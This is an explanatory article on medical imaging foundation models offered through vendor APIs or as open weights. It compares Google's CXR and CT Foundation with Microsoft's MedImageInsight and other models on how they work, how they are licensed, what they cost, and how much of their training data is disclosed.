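# Pretrained medical imaging models sold through commercial APIs: what clinical users gain and give up

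## How a clinic builds a diagnostic tool on another company's model

A developer trains a foundation model once, on a large and broad set of data, and other people then adapt it to many specific tasks. In medical imaging the data are X-rays, CT scans, microscope slides or photographs of skin, often hundreds of thousands of them, sometimes with doctors' reports. Google and Microsoft have trained such models, as have smaller companies like HOPPR, which specialises in medical imaging. Some developers let anyone download the model. Others keep it on their own computers and offer it through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send an image over the network and receive a list of numbers.

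The clinical users are hospitals, clinical research groups and device makers. They ask narrow questions, such as whether a chest X-ray shows tuberculosis or a head scan shows a bleed. Training a model from scratch to answer one such question takes a large set of expert-labelled images and the computing power to process them. *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest Radiography Model Development* (Uddin and Sellergren, 2022) gives the expense of those labelled sets as a reason for releasing CXR Foundation, Google's chest X-ray (CXR) model. A clinical user who starts from CXR Foundation trains only a small final part of the diagnostic tool, and Google built the rest. What the user gains and gives up depends on where the model runs and who can change it.

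### One chest X-ray, from archive to prediction

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Its archive stores X-rays in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. Each file contains pixel values and tags, which are labelled fields describing the patient, the machine and the image. Google's *CXR Foundation serving API*, the developer guide for running the model as a web service, requires more than a dozen tags. They include the number of rows and columns, the bits per pixel, and the photometric interpretation, which records whether a low value means black or white. The samples-per-pixel tag must equal 1, which rules out colour images.

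The next step is preprocessing. Raw X-ray values usually span a wider range than a display shows, so the software has to choose a range of values, called a window, to spread across the greys. Values below the window turn black, and values above it turn white. The CXR Foundation service takes this mapping from a lookup table in the file if there is one, and otherwise from two tags that give the window's centre and width. If two programs choose different windows, they produce different pictures of the same chest, and the model's output will differ too.

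The hospital's software now sends a request to the endpoint, the network address that receives images and returns the model's output. The request can contain either the image itself, encoded as text, or a link to the hospital's stored file with an access token that lets the service fetch it. Google advises against putting images inside the request for large-scale work. One request can cover several images. The service returns the results in the same order, each with its numbers or an error message, along with fields that identify the model and its version.

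Behind the endpoint is the encoder, the part of the foundation model that turns an image into an embedding. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises an image for use by another model. In symbols,

z = f(x)

where x is the preprocessed image, f is the encoder and z is the embedding. The length of z depends on the model and is the same for every image. Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*, ran the first version of CXR Foundation over a public collection of more than 370,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and got 4,096 numbers for each. Version 2.0 returns 32 lists of 768 numbers, according to the model card, Google's *CXR Foundation*. MedImageInsight, a Microsoft model that covers many types of image, returns 1,024.

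The useful information in z is how near it lies to other embeddings, which depends on how Google trained the encoder f. No single number in z stands for heart size or fluid in the lung. Google's engineers used 821,544 chest X-rays from India and the United States, which they had labeled normal or abnormal. They trained f with supervised contrastive learning, which adjusts the encoder so that images get similar embeddings if they share a label and dissimilar ones if they don't. They also trained the later versions on the radiology reports that accompanied the images.

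The clinical user supplies the classifier head, the small model that answers one clinical question from the embedding. Its simplest form is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·z + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding z. The product w·z multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant added to that sum. The function sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts the total to a value p between 0 and 1. A total of −1.5 gives p = 0.18, and a total of 2 gives p = 0.88.

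To find w and b, the hospital collects X-rays for which it already knows the answer and obtains an embedding for each. A training program then adjusts w and b to make the following loss, averaged over all the images, as small as possible:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 if the patient had a pneumothorax and 0 if not, so the loss is largest where the head was confident and wrong. This training doesn't change f, which is therefore called a frozen encoder, and the hospital needs to compute each embedding only once. It can reuse the stored embeddings for a second head that detects fractures or misplaced tubes, both among the uses in Google's *CXR Foundation Model*.

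Heads can be more complex than logistic regression. Sellergren and colleagues supplied code for a small neural network with two hidden layers. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (Shin, Marshall and Komorowski, 2025) compares CXR Foundation with MedImageInsight by fitting LightGBM classifiers, which sum the outputs of many small decision trees, to embeddings from each model. It uses the same preprocessing and classifiers for both, so that only the encoder differs.

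The head outputs a number, p, and the user picks a decision threshold and flags every patient whose p exceeds it. A lower threshold misses fewer collapsed lungs but raises more false alarms. In a bias study catalogued in the Radiological Society of North America's *Chest Radiography Foundation Model (as studied for bias)*, the researchers set each head's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.20, so each head wrongly flagged one in five people without the disease. A clinic might well want a different rate.

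Reading p as the patient's actual chance of disease can be misleading. If half of the training images showed a pneumothorax but only 2% of the clinic's patients have one, a p of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of about 2%, even if the head is otherwise well fitted. The user holds b and can correct it to account for this difference.

The usual measure of accuracy, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not detect this problem. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It depends only on how the head ranks patients, so changing b shifts every p but leaves the AUC unchanged. A head with an excellent AUC can therefore have a threshold that is useless in clinical use.

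### A whole CT scan in 1,408 numbers

CT Foundation, which Google released in October 2024, applies the same scheme to three-dimensional scans. Archives store a CT scan as a stack of separate two-dimensional slices. At 512 by 512 pixels, a scan of 300 slices contains about 79 million values. The API accepted the raw DICOM files, sorted the slices, assembled them into a volume, ran the encoder and returned 1,408 numbers, as Kiraly and Traverse (2024) describe in *Taking medical imaging embeddings 3D*.

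Google had trained the encoder on more than half a million CT volumes, each with its radiology report. The training rewarded the model for reproducing the report's text from the scan and for placing each scan close to its own report in the embedding space. The engineers first trained a model on two-dimensional medical images and then extended it to sequences of slices, using an architecture that other researchers had designed for video.

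A logistic-regression head on these embeddings has 1,408 weights and one constant, so the clinical user's own model has 1,409 parameters. Kiraly and Traverse used small neural networks as somewhat larger heads and still trained them on an ordinary processor in a browser notebook. By comparison, the image encoder in MedImageInsight has 360 million parameters.

Google held the encoder and, for CT, all of the preprocessing. The user held the original scans, the labels, w, b and the threshold. Google's CT preprocessing spares the user much tedious work with DICOM files, but it also makes z depend on software the user cannot see. A change in how that software sorts or scales the slices could alter z even if the encoder's weights stayed the same.

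A head also works only with the encoder the user trained it for. The first version of CXR Foundation returned 4,096 numbers per image. One of the two outputs of version 2.0 has 32 lists of 128 numbers, which is also 4,096 in total. A clinic could therefore multiply its old weights w by the new numbers without getting an error message, but the resulting p would be meaningless.

Fine-tuning, the alternative to a frozen encoder, trains the encoder's own weights further for a particular task or site. Uddin and Sellergren present it as an option for users with enough data. Some vendors offer it as a service in which the user sends labelled images and the vendor adjusts a copy of the model, so the weights never leave the vendor's computers. Some models can also be used without training a head. CXR Foundation has a text encoder as well as an image encoder, so software can check whether an X-ray's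 embedding is closer to that of "pleural effusion present" or that of "normal X-ray". Google reports that this works better than a trained head when there are very few labelled images, and tends to work worse when there are many.

### Four kinds of access

Clinical users reach these models by four routes, and the routes differ in who can change the encoder.

| Kind of access | Where the encoder runs | Who holds its weights | What the user receives |
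|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted endpoint | The vendor's computers | The vendor alone | Usually embeddings |
| User-deployed endpoint | The user's own cloud account | The user, under a licence | Embeddings |
| Downloaded weights | Local machines | The user, under a licence | Embeddings |
| Finished medical device | Wherever the manufacturer's product runs | The manufacturer or its supplier | A finding or an alert |

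Users of a vendor-hosted endpoint never receive the model's weights. CT Foundation worked this way, and so does MedImageInsight Premium, which Microsoft runs as a managed service. The vendor also sets the conditions of use. *Health AI Developer Foundations* (Kiraly, Baur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google allowed its hosted endpoints to be used only for research with de-identified data.

A user-deployed endpoint uses open weights, which users can download and run themselves under a licence that may restrict use. The user installs them in an account at a cloud provider. Google offers CXR Foundation as a container, a package that includes the preprocessing code, and Microsoft lists *MedImageInsight* in its catalogue as a model that customers can deploy on Azure, its cloud. Google or Microsoft still owns the machines, but the user decides which version of the model to install and when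 to replace it.

A hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't need a cloud provider, but it has to do more of the work itself. Kiraly and colleagues call this the most flexible way to use a model and note that developers must convert their data into the format it requires. The downloadable CXR Foundation takes a PNG image in a particular wrapper, ideally at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so the hospital's own programmers have to get the windowing right.

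With a finished medical device, the manufacturer has already chosen the encoder, trained the heads and set the thresholds, and a regulator has reviewed the result for a stated use. Aidoc's CARE Multi-Triage CT Body, for example, sorts CT cases by urgency. It is built on a CT foundation model and has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. In August 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance programme, approved an extra payment for eligible inpatient use, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026). An embedding model has no comparable standing. Google states that CXR Foundation produces no predictions or diagnoses on its own, and Microsoft states that its imaging models are not intended for clinical use as supplied.

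The term "API" can refer to an endpoint hosted by the vendor or one deployed by the user. Both answer requests over the network, and the code that calls them can be almost identical and may differ by only a single line. In the command that Sellergren and colleagues published in 2023, the address leads to a Google project, and outsiders had to apply for access. In Google's current instructions for CXR Foundation, users fill in their own project in the same part of the address. If a paper's methods section mentions only "the CXR Foundation API", readers can't tell whether Google or the researchers controlled the model, and therefore whether anyone outside Google could run the same encoder again.

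### What the companies have released and withdrawn

Google first offered its imaging models to researchers through hosted APIs, starting with CXR Foundation in July 2022. It added APIs for skin and pathology images in March 2024 and CT Foundation on 21 October 2024. On 25 November, Thelin and Kirmizibayrak (2024) announced open weights for the X-ray, skin and pathology models in *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models*. They explained that many researchers had asked to download the models because their data could not leave the institution, and that others wanted to develop tools for clinical care, which the research endpoints did not permit. The new terms allowed commercial products.

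CT Foundation was not part of that release and remained available only through Google's endpoint. One general reason to keep a model behind an endpoint, according to Kiraly and colleagues, is that some dataset owners forbid the release of models trained on their data, and hosting still lets outsiders use those models.

Microsoft, by contrast, released MedImageInsight with open weights in October 2024 and later added a proprietary version, MedImageInsight Premium. Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action* announced Premium as available in the company's model catalogue in November 2025, but a later page, *Health and Life Sciences AI Frontiers*, gives June 2026 as the start of the private preview. Premium has the same architecture as the open model, but Microsoft keeps its weights closed and continues to retrain them. The open version is still in the catalogue alongside Premium.

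Other companies now sell in the same market, including HOPPR, whose API lets developers fine-tune a chest X-ray model on their own labelled images and receive prediction scores (Imaging Technology News, 2025). HOPPR's platform has been on sale in Amazon's cloud marketplace since June 2026, and in October the company agreed to supply its models to healthcare providers through CARPL.ai, another imaging platform, according to *HOPPR, CARPL.ai Announce Collaboration* (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

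In pathology, a microscope slide is too large for one embedding. Google's Path Foundation returns 384 numbers for each patch of 224 by 224 pixels, and a single slide can need tens of thousands of patches. Proscia, a pathology software company, computes patch embeddings for its customers. Its service started in 2024 with four encoders from other developers (Imaging Technology News, 2024) and soon added H-optimus-0, an open-source model from Bioptimus (Business Wire, *Bioptimus and Proscia Collaborate to Accelerate AI Innovation in Scientific Research*). Customers who choose H-optimus-0 pay for hosting and could in principle run the same encoder elsewhere.

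Google has ended its hosted service for CT. By December 2025 it had posted a notice that "All research endpoint programs are now closed", and it now lists CT Foundation under "Legacy Models", with no open weights. A research group that trained a head on the 1,408-number embeddings can still use the ones it saved, but it has no official way to get embeddings for new scans. CXR Foundation and the skin model are also listed as legacy, but their weights can still be downloaded, so tools built on them can keep running. For CT, Google's newer open model is MedGemma 1.5, which was released in January 2026 and handles CT volumes as well as other medical images and text. Its internal numbers don't correspond to CT Foundation's, so anyone who switches has to train a new head.

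## The case for letting the vendor run the model

A hospital that downloads an encoder has to rent or buy a server with a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs large neural networks), keep it running at night, patch it and fix it when it fails. Microsoft starts from this burden in *Premium Healthcare AI models*, the sales page for its two vendor-hosted imaging models. The company says that customers who tried its open models thought the science was ready, but that most organisations were not set up to run GPUs around the clock, maintain the infrastructure and validate the outputs.

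HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with an outside company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. The agreement obliges the company to protect the data. Microsoft's BAA covers the Premium endpoints, which also fall under Azure's security audits. Hospitals that install open weights have to handle compliance and audit trails themselves. The difference is probably smaller for a hospital that installs the open model in its own Azure account, since it starts from much the same audited infrastructure, but it still has to configure and monitor its own setup.

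Microsoft also promises a service-level agreement, a contract that commits it to a standard of availability and support. Users of the open model get community support through GitHub. The sales page doesn't list an uptime percentage, which a hospital would want to know before relying on the endpoint for anything urgent.

Simpler purchasing is another reason to let the vendor run the model. Microsoft writes, "Hospital CIOs want one purchase order, one invoice, one accountable vendor." Microsoft accepts accountability for the endpoint's availability, its security and the governance of the model, so the hospital knows whom to call if the endpoint goes down or someone breaks into it. The customer remains solely responsible for any clinical use.

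The evidence that hospitals want vendors to run the model is thin, since it comes from Microsoft's own summary of customer feedback. The company names three organisations but doesn't describe any of them as using a model in routine care. Sectra, an imaging software company, has explored using MedImageInsight to work out how a scanner was set up for an exam. The University of Wisconsin is exploring whether CxrReportGen, Microsoft's report-writing model, can pick out normal X-rays, and Milvue, a radiology AI company, is fine-tuning the same model for bones and joints. The argument is still plausible without a survey, because a small hospital may well have nobody who can run a GPU server.

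### What the Premium models offer

MedImageInsight Premium has the same architecture as the open model and covers the same nine kinds of imaging, so customers pay for the retrained weights and the service around them. The open model is static; version 2, which Microsoft issued in September 2026, changed the documentation but not the weights. Retraining gives customers a better model without any work on their part, but it makes old results harder to reproduce.

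Microsoft claims that Premium scores 7 to 15% higher than the open model on standard benchmarks and needs up to 50% less labelled data for a new task. The benchmarks are public, but Microsoft ran the Premium evaluation internally, and outsiders can't download the weights to repeat it on their own machines.

The more detailed numbers that Microsoft published in November 2025 are less impressive. They give the relative gain in AUC over the open model on six tasks:

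| Task | Relative gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Lung CT | 9.9% |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 7.2% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 5.8% |
| X-ray exam type | 2.9% |
| Photographs of the retina | 1.9% |
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | 1.5% |

Only two of the six reach 7%, and the average is 4.9%. A relative gain of 5.8% would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.85. Because an AUC can't exceed 1.0, a 15% gain is possible only where the open model scores below about 0.87, and on some tasks it already scores much higher. The open model reached a mean AUC of 0.931 on 8,842 chest X-rays from the University of Wisconsin, according to *Medical imaging embeddings bake-off* (jamesonmerkow, 2025), a post on Microsoft's healthcare blog. Even a perfect model would gain only 7.4% on that task. A hospital should therefore run the open model on its own images first, to see how much room for improvement there is.

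CxrReportGen Premium drafts a written report from a chest X-ray and links each finding to the region of the image where the model detected it. It can also take into account the reason for the exam and the patient's earlier reports. Microsoft fine-tuned it on about 160,000 exams from 67,000 patients. Microsoft reports that, in an internal evaluation, it scored 22.3% higher than the open version on CheXbert F1, which measures whether the draft mentions the same findings as the radiologist's report, and 619% higher on ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of consecutive words. A model can raise its ROUGE-2 score a great deal by picking up the phrasing of a particular set of reports, so CheXbert F1 is the better guide to clinical content.

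Microsoft describes this second model inconsistently. The sales page lists an image encoder called BiomedCLIP combined with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model. The model card, *CxrReportGen-Premium*, instead lists the base model as Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A buyer should ask which of them runs behind the endpoint.

Customers can fine-tune CxrReportGen Premium with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

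W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and d columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Only B and A change during training. With d = 4,096 and r = 64, the highest rank that Microsoft supports, B and A together hold about 524,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. A hospital can use this method to adapt the model to its own report style for a small fraction of what retraining the whole model would cost.

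Microsoft charges for fine-tuning by the image and the epoch (one pass through the training images), but its published rates are inconsistent. Fine-tuning MedImageInsight Premium on 10,000 images for ten epochs would cost $56 at the rate in the price table, but 42 cents at the rate in a sentence just below it. The same job on CxrReportGen Premium would cost $10 or $57, depending on which rate is used. The discrepancy matters little to a hospital's budget, because paying radiologists to label 10,000 images would cost far more than any of these sums.

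### When self-hosting a report generator breaks even

Premium customers pay no hosting fee. The list price is $0.673 per 1,000 images for MedImageInsight Premium and $2.18 per 1,000 for CxrReportGen Premium, so 500,000 embeddings cost about $337 and 500,000 draft reports about $1,090. Microsoft calls these prices planning targets and may change them before general release, but its *Accelerating healthcare and life sciences discovery with AI* (2025, updated June 2026) still listed them on 3 October.

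For comparison, Microsoft estimates that a hospital running the open CxrReportGen on two A100s, a powerful type of Nvidia GPU, would pay about $64,000 a year. This assumes pay-as-you-go cloud prices and machines that never switch off. If F is that fixed yearly cost and p is the vendor's price per image, the two options cost the same at

N = F / p

images a year. Microsoft puts N at roughly 39 million. But $64,000 divided by the list price gives about 29 million. The higher figure matches the discounted price of $1.63 per 1,000, which includes 25% off for Azure customers with a consumption discount. It would also match the list price if staff time and monitoring added about $21,000 a year to the cost of self-hosting. Microsoft mentions such overhead but doesn't put a number on it.

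Two A100s might not be able to process that many images. In Microsoft's load tests of the Premium model, one A100 handled 587 images an hour, or 10.3 million a year for two. If the open model runs at a similar speed, two fully occupied GPUs would cost $6.22 per 1,000 images, nearly three times the Premium list price. Adding GPUs would raise cost in proportion to capacity, so self-hosting would never break even, and the case for the API would be stronger than Microsoft claims.

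The throughput figure is hard to reconcile, though, with Microsoft's claim that the model drafts a report in under one second. At one second per image, a GPU would finish 3,600 images an hour and two would finish 63 million a year, so the two machines could reach the break-even point. Microsoft also says that Premium is 2.64 times cheaper than running an equivalent model on Google's cloud, but it calculated this from Google's hourly GPU prices and its own throughput figures. Google doesn't sell this model at that price, and the ratio would change with the throughput.

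None of this matters much for a single hospital, where the vendor's price for drafting reports is hard to beat. Microsoft describes its typical radiology customer as reading 1 to 10 million chest X-rays a year, which would cost $2,180 to $21,800 at list price, far below $64,000. Even a hospital that paid for GPU time only while it had X-rays to process would spend about $3,100 on 500,000 of them at Microsoft's measured throughput, compared with $1,090 for Premium.

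### What embeddings cost to compute

The $64,000 estimate is for a model that writes text, which takes much more computation per image than producing one embedding, so it is a poor guide to the cost of tools built on embeddings.

A more useful comparison comes from Microsoft engineers building a search tool for imaging archives. They used the open model MedImageInsight to identify the body part and orientation in about 120,000 images, running it on a cloud machine with a T4, a smaller and older GPU, at about $1.40 an hour. When the rest of their software ran on ordinary processors, the job took 108 hours and the MedImageInsight machine cost $151. When the rest of the software also ran on a GPU, the job took 15 hours and that machine cost $21. The model did the same work in both runs, so most of the $151 paid for time when the machine was idle.

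At Premium's list price the same 120,000 images would cost $81, which falls between the two. The T4 machine is cheaper than Premium if it receives more than about 2,080 images an hour ($1.40 divided by $0.000673) and more expensive if it receives fewer. For 500,000 images the engineers' figures work out as follows:

| How the hospital computes 500,000 embeddings | Machine time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
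| MedImageInsight Premium at list price | None to manage | $337 |
| MedImageInsight Premium with the 25% discount | None to manage | $252 |
| Open model on a T4, busy (8,000 images an hour) | 62.5 hours | $88 |
| Open model on a T4, mostly waiting (1,111 an hour) | 450 hours | $630 |
| Open model on a T4 that runs all year | 8,760 hours | $12,264 |

The answer therefore depends on when the images arrive. A research group that embeds an archive once can keep the machine busy and then switch it off, but a hospital that wants to flag collapsed lungs can't save up its X-rays for a weekly batch. At 500,000 images a year, an average of 57 an hour, an always-on T4 would cost the hospital 36 times as much as Premium. The T4 would break even at about 18 million images a year, which is well within its capacity but far more than most hospitals produce.

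Google's measurements suggest that embeddings can be cheaper still. Kiraly and colleagues timed Path Foundation, Google's pathology encoder, on a machine that cost $3.12 an hour and had one V100, an older GPU than the A100. Near capacity, it produced about 961,000 embeddings an hour from images sent with the request, so 500,000 would take about half an hour and cost $1.62. Those images were patches of 224 by 224 pixels, and a chest X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 has 21 times as many pixels. If the cost rose in proportion, 500,000 X-rays would cost about $34. This is a rough estimate, since a different encoder could be much slower. Leaving the machine on all year would cost about $27,300, so the saving again depends on switching it off.

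The cost of staff time strengthens Microsoft's argument even for batch work. Running the open model on a busy T4 saves $249 compared with Premium, enough to pay for a little over three hours of an engineer's time if that time costs the hospital $75 an hour. Microsoft estimates that packaging and deploying the open model takes about an hour, so a competent team might still save money, but a team doing it for the first time probably wouldn't. With either option, the hospital still has to get images out of its archive and check the results.

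### Preprocessing and weights that a developer can't release

Google's case for endpoints has more to do with access than with price. Kiraly and colleagues argue that an endpoint can fetch and prepare the images and that a cloud service can add machines when demand rises. In their own timings, with the same pathology encoder on the same machine, they got 988,000 embeddings an hour from images in Google's DICOM store but only 244,000 from files in its general-purpose cloud storage. They attribute the difference mainly to optimised data retrieval for the DICOM store. Even in the fastest set-up, the GPU was busy only about a quarter of the time, so a hospital that bought a better GPU without improving its data pipeline might gain very little.

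Small research teams used Google's endpoints. Researchers at University College London used Path Foundation to help distinguish types of sarcoma, and a team at Guy's and St Thomas' in London used CXR Foundation to look for necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease, in X-rays of newborns. But users can get good preprocessing without having the vendor run the model, because the containers they deploy themselves include it too.

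The argument about training data is harder to rebut. If a dataset's terms forbid releasing models trained on it, or the data are too sensitive for a release to be feasible, the hospital has no open version to choose. It can either use the vendor's API or do without what the encoder learned from those images. If the images cover rare diseases or patient groups that public datasets leave out, the hospital's tool could work less well for those patients without them.

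It is unclear how often this happens, because Kiraly and colleagues don't name the datasets or the Google models affected. Google's 2024 release of open weights left out CT Foundation and HeAR, a model of health sounds such as coughs, possibly because of restrictions on the data. Terms also differ between datasets, and those that forbid releasing a model's weights may not allow a company to sell the model's outputs either.

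Microsoft gives a different reason for keeping the Premium weights closed, which is to protect its own and its customers' intellectual property. This is a business decision that Microsoft could presumably make differently, as it did when it released the open MedImageInsight under the permissive MIT licence. If a vendor says it can't release the weights, a hospital should ask whether a dataset's terms forbid it or the vendor prefers not to. If the terms forbid it, the hospital will have no copy to use when the vendor closes the endpoint.

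## The case for running the model inside the hospital

If a hospital runs the model itself, it decides when the model changes and doesn't have to send patient images to the vendor. It can download weights someone else has trained, or train a model on its own archive, alone or with other hospitals. Downloading is far cheaper, but the hospital then relies on training data that it usually can't inspect.

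### Why Google added downloads

Researchers had made millions of calls to Google's endpoints by the time Google released the weights in November 2024. Kiraly and colleagues, like Google in its announcement, say Google released them to allow use beyond research and use on images that may not be sent to an outside cloud. They add that developers who have the weights can build the encoder into their existing software or combine it with other models for real-time use.

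In its *Frequently asked questions*, Google now recommends that developers host an open health model themselves if they are building a regulated product that needs strict change control, or if the model has to run on a scanner or in a mobile clinic with patchy internet. It gives the same advice to anyone who needs to alter the model substantially or keep full control over where the data go. It steers everyone else towards Gemini, its general-purpose model, which it runs as a paid service. Google gives the health models away, which makes its advice to self-host somewhat more credible.

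Change control is probably the best of these reasons. A device maker tests one version of a model and submits the results to a regulator, and a downloaded model stays at that version until the maker replaces it. Access to the weights also helps with bias audits, which is why Ben Glocker, an imaging researcher at Imperial College London, has called for it.

### What the licences allow

Google's licence is much more restrictive than Microsoft's. Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), a company may build and sell products based on CXR Foundation, but it has to pass Google's restrictions on to anyone it distributes the model to. Google counts offering the model over an API as distribution, so a university hospital that ran CXR Foundation for smaller hospitals nearby would have to bind them to the same restrictions.

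Microsoft released the open MedImageInsight under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice.

| | Google's health model terms | MIT licence (open MedImageInsight) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial products | Allowed | Allowed |
| Passing the model on | Recipients must accept Google's use restrictions | Recipients must get the copyright and licence notice |
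| Regulatory approval | A distributor must seek it where applicable | Not mentioned, but the law still applies |
| Ending the licence | Google can end it in some circumstances | No termination clause |
| Legal claims | The user must cover Google's costs in many cases | No such duty |
| Warranty | None | None |

The termination clause matters most to a hospital that wants to use the model for years. Google can end the agreement if the user breaks it, or if Google reasonably concludes that a regulator may treat it as the manufacturer of a medical device because of what the user is doing. The user must then delete every copy of the model and every "model derivative".

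A fine-tuned encoder is clearly a derivative. Google's definition excludes outputs, so the hospital could keep its saved embeddings. A classifier head's status is less clear. It is a separate small model, but the definition also covers "all works based on" Google's models. A hospital should ask a lawyer about this before relying on one.

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is part of the licence, and the company can revise the policy after a hospital has downloaded the model. Google also reserves the right to restrict use remotely, though it would have no obvious way to do so on a server with no internet connection.

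Under the MIT licence, developers called lion-ai have already downloaded Microsoft's weights from Azure, removed code they thought unnecessary and posted a simpler version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anyone who has such a copy could keep using it if Microsoft took the original down. Microsoft's model card warns against clinical use of the model as supplied, but this appears to be a disclaimer rather than a licence condition. A device maker can therefore build on the model but has to do all the clinical validation.

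### Open weights without the training data

Google describes its health models as "open-weight, not open-source". It releases the weights and the code for running the models, but not all of the code that produced those weights.

Most of the training images are private too. Google's *CXR Foundation model card* lists 243,324 images from the public MIMIC-CXR collection in Boston, 165,182 from a medical centre in Illinois and 485,082 from five hospitals in India. The Illinois and Indian images, 73% of those listed, are private. The three figures add up to 893,588, but the card gives the total as 821,544, and outsiders can't check which is right. Google also warns that the model may not work well on patients from other countries or on scanners from manufacturers missing from the training data. A hospital in Brazil can't search the training set for its own make of scanner, though it can test the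 model on its own X-rays.

MedImageInsight has a similar gap. Microsoft trained it on 3,786,210 images, of which 1,832,206 (48%) came from proprietary sources. People who have the weights can run the model and examine it, but they can't rebuild it or be sure that their test images are new to it. For example, both companies trained on MIMIC-CXR, so Shin, Marshall and Komorowski's comparison on that collection used images from a source both encoders had learned from. Readers can find this overlap because both companies list MIMIC-CXR, but they couldn't find the same problem in the private data.

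Google had tried nearly the opposite arrangement in 2023. In *Medical AI Research Foundations*, Azizi, Freyberg and colleagues (2023) released code and a family of encoders called REMEDIS, trained only on public X-rays and pathology slides. Users had to complete a training course and sign an agreement, and the terms in PhysioNet's *Medical AI Foundations Checkpoints* limited them to research. A hospital could therefore find out what data REMEDIS was trained on but couldn't build a product on it. CXR Foundation can be used in products, but users can't see most of its training data.

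Many developers don't release their models' weights. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 models described in journals and found public weights for 35 and public code for 48. If a model has public code but no public weights, a hospital has to find its own images and repeat the training.

Some academic groups release their models on more generous terms. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) presents VoxelFM, a CT model trained on more than 137,000 studies, whose weights and training code are public. It matched or beat four other CT foundation models in every category of task, and its developers concluded that current CT models work much better as feature extractors for small classifiers than as the image component of a system that writes reports. A research group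 that lost access to CT Foundation could train new heads on VoxelFM. For MRI, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the model in *MRI-CORE* on more than six million slices at Duke University and released it under a permissive licence. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on 13 segmentation tasks (outlining organs or lesions) with limited training data.

### The European network's position

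In *Foundation models for radiology*, de Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the AI for Health Imaging network, which links five EU-funded projects that develop and test imaging AI. They object that large companies publish little or nothing about the data behind language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They think this conflicts with the traceability principle of FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy medical AI, and with the EU AI Act's transparency rules for high-risk systems. They want developers to use open-source software and document their data thoroughly.

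Their criticism of language models applies equally to MedImageInsight Premium, because Microsoft describes the retraining data only as "enterprise-grade data". Google names the countries and gives the counts for CXR Foundation, which is better but still short of full documentation. Anyone who accepts the network's argument should want full documentation as well as downloadable weights.

The network also wants hospitals to keep testing models after release, because accuracy can fall as scanners, imaging protocols and patients change. De Almeida and colleagues propose that many institutions share the work of validating and retraining models, so that no single company controls it. VAI-B, a Swedish project, already collects data from several institutions and runs different developers' models on them. In Germany's RACOON, hospitals with powerful computers train models and hospitals with weaker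 ones help validate them. The network concedes that such a system might not cure bias or poor generalisation, but doctors would at least know when a model needs an update.

### Training on the hospital's own archive

A hospital that trains its own model starts with images from its own scanners and patients. A model trained on other patients can perform poorly, and De Almeida and colleagues give RETFound as an example. RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images, was trained on a diverse Western population. When researchers tested it on an Asian population, it had no advantage over models trained on ordinary photographs.

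The hospital also knows which patients are in the training set, so it can keep them out of the test set. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, did this for Neuro-VL, a model that answers questions about brain scans and drafts reports. For *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) collected 961,683 MRI and CT studies from 440,236 patients, each with a radiologist's report. They set aside the studies from July 2025 onwards for validation and testing. If a patient had been scanned both before and after that date, they moved all of that patient's studies out of the training set.

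Zhao and colleagues compared Neuro-VL with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on 31,975 questions with fixed answers. Neuro-VL did better than each on 16 of 17 combinations of task and test group, by an average of 15.9 percentage points over GPT-5.4 and 16.9 over Gemma 4. Its lead over MedGemma 1.5, Google's open health model, was larger. On children's scans, Neuro-VL answered 89.2% of questions correctly, against 61.8% for GPT-5.4. When a question about a normal scan wrongly assumed an abnormality in a named place, Neuro-VL did not report one 97.3% of the time, against 51.4% for GPT-5.4.

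These differences are large, but GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer general-purpose models may have narrowed them. All the tests used past scans. A language model judged the draft reports, after the team had checked the model's preferences against those of three clinical experts. A study of doctors working with Neuro-VL is under way.

The amount of specialised training data is a likelier explanation for the model's performance than the match between that data and Michigan's own scanners, although it is hard to be sure. Much of the test material came from 24 public datasets covering 21 countries, and a model that merely fitted Michigan's scanners would probably have done badly on it. A company with a million brain scans might have built an equally good model.

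The Michigan team also relied on outside companies' models. Neuro-VL generates its answers with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, and the team used OpenAI's GPT-5 models to turn radiologists' reports into training questions. Zhao and colleagues have released the weights and code, so other hospitals can download Neuro-VL. The usual drawback is that those hospitals haven't seen the training data.

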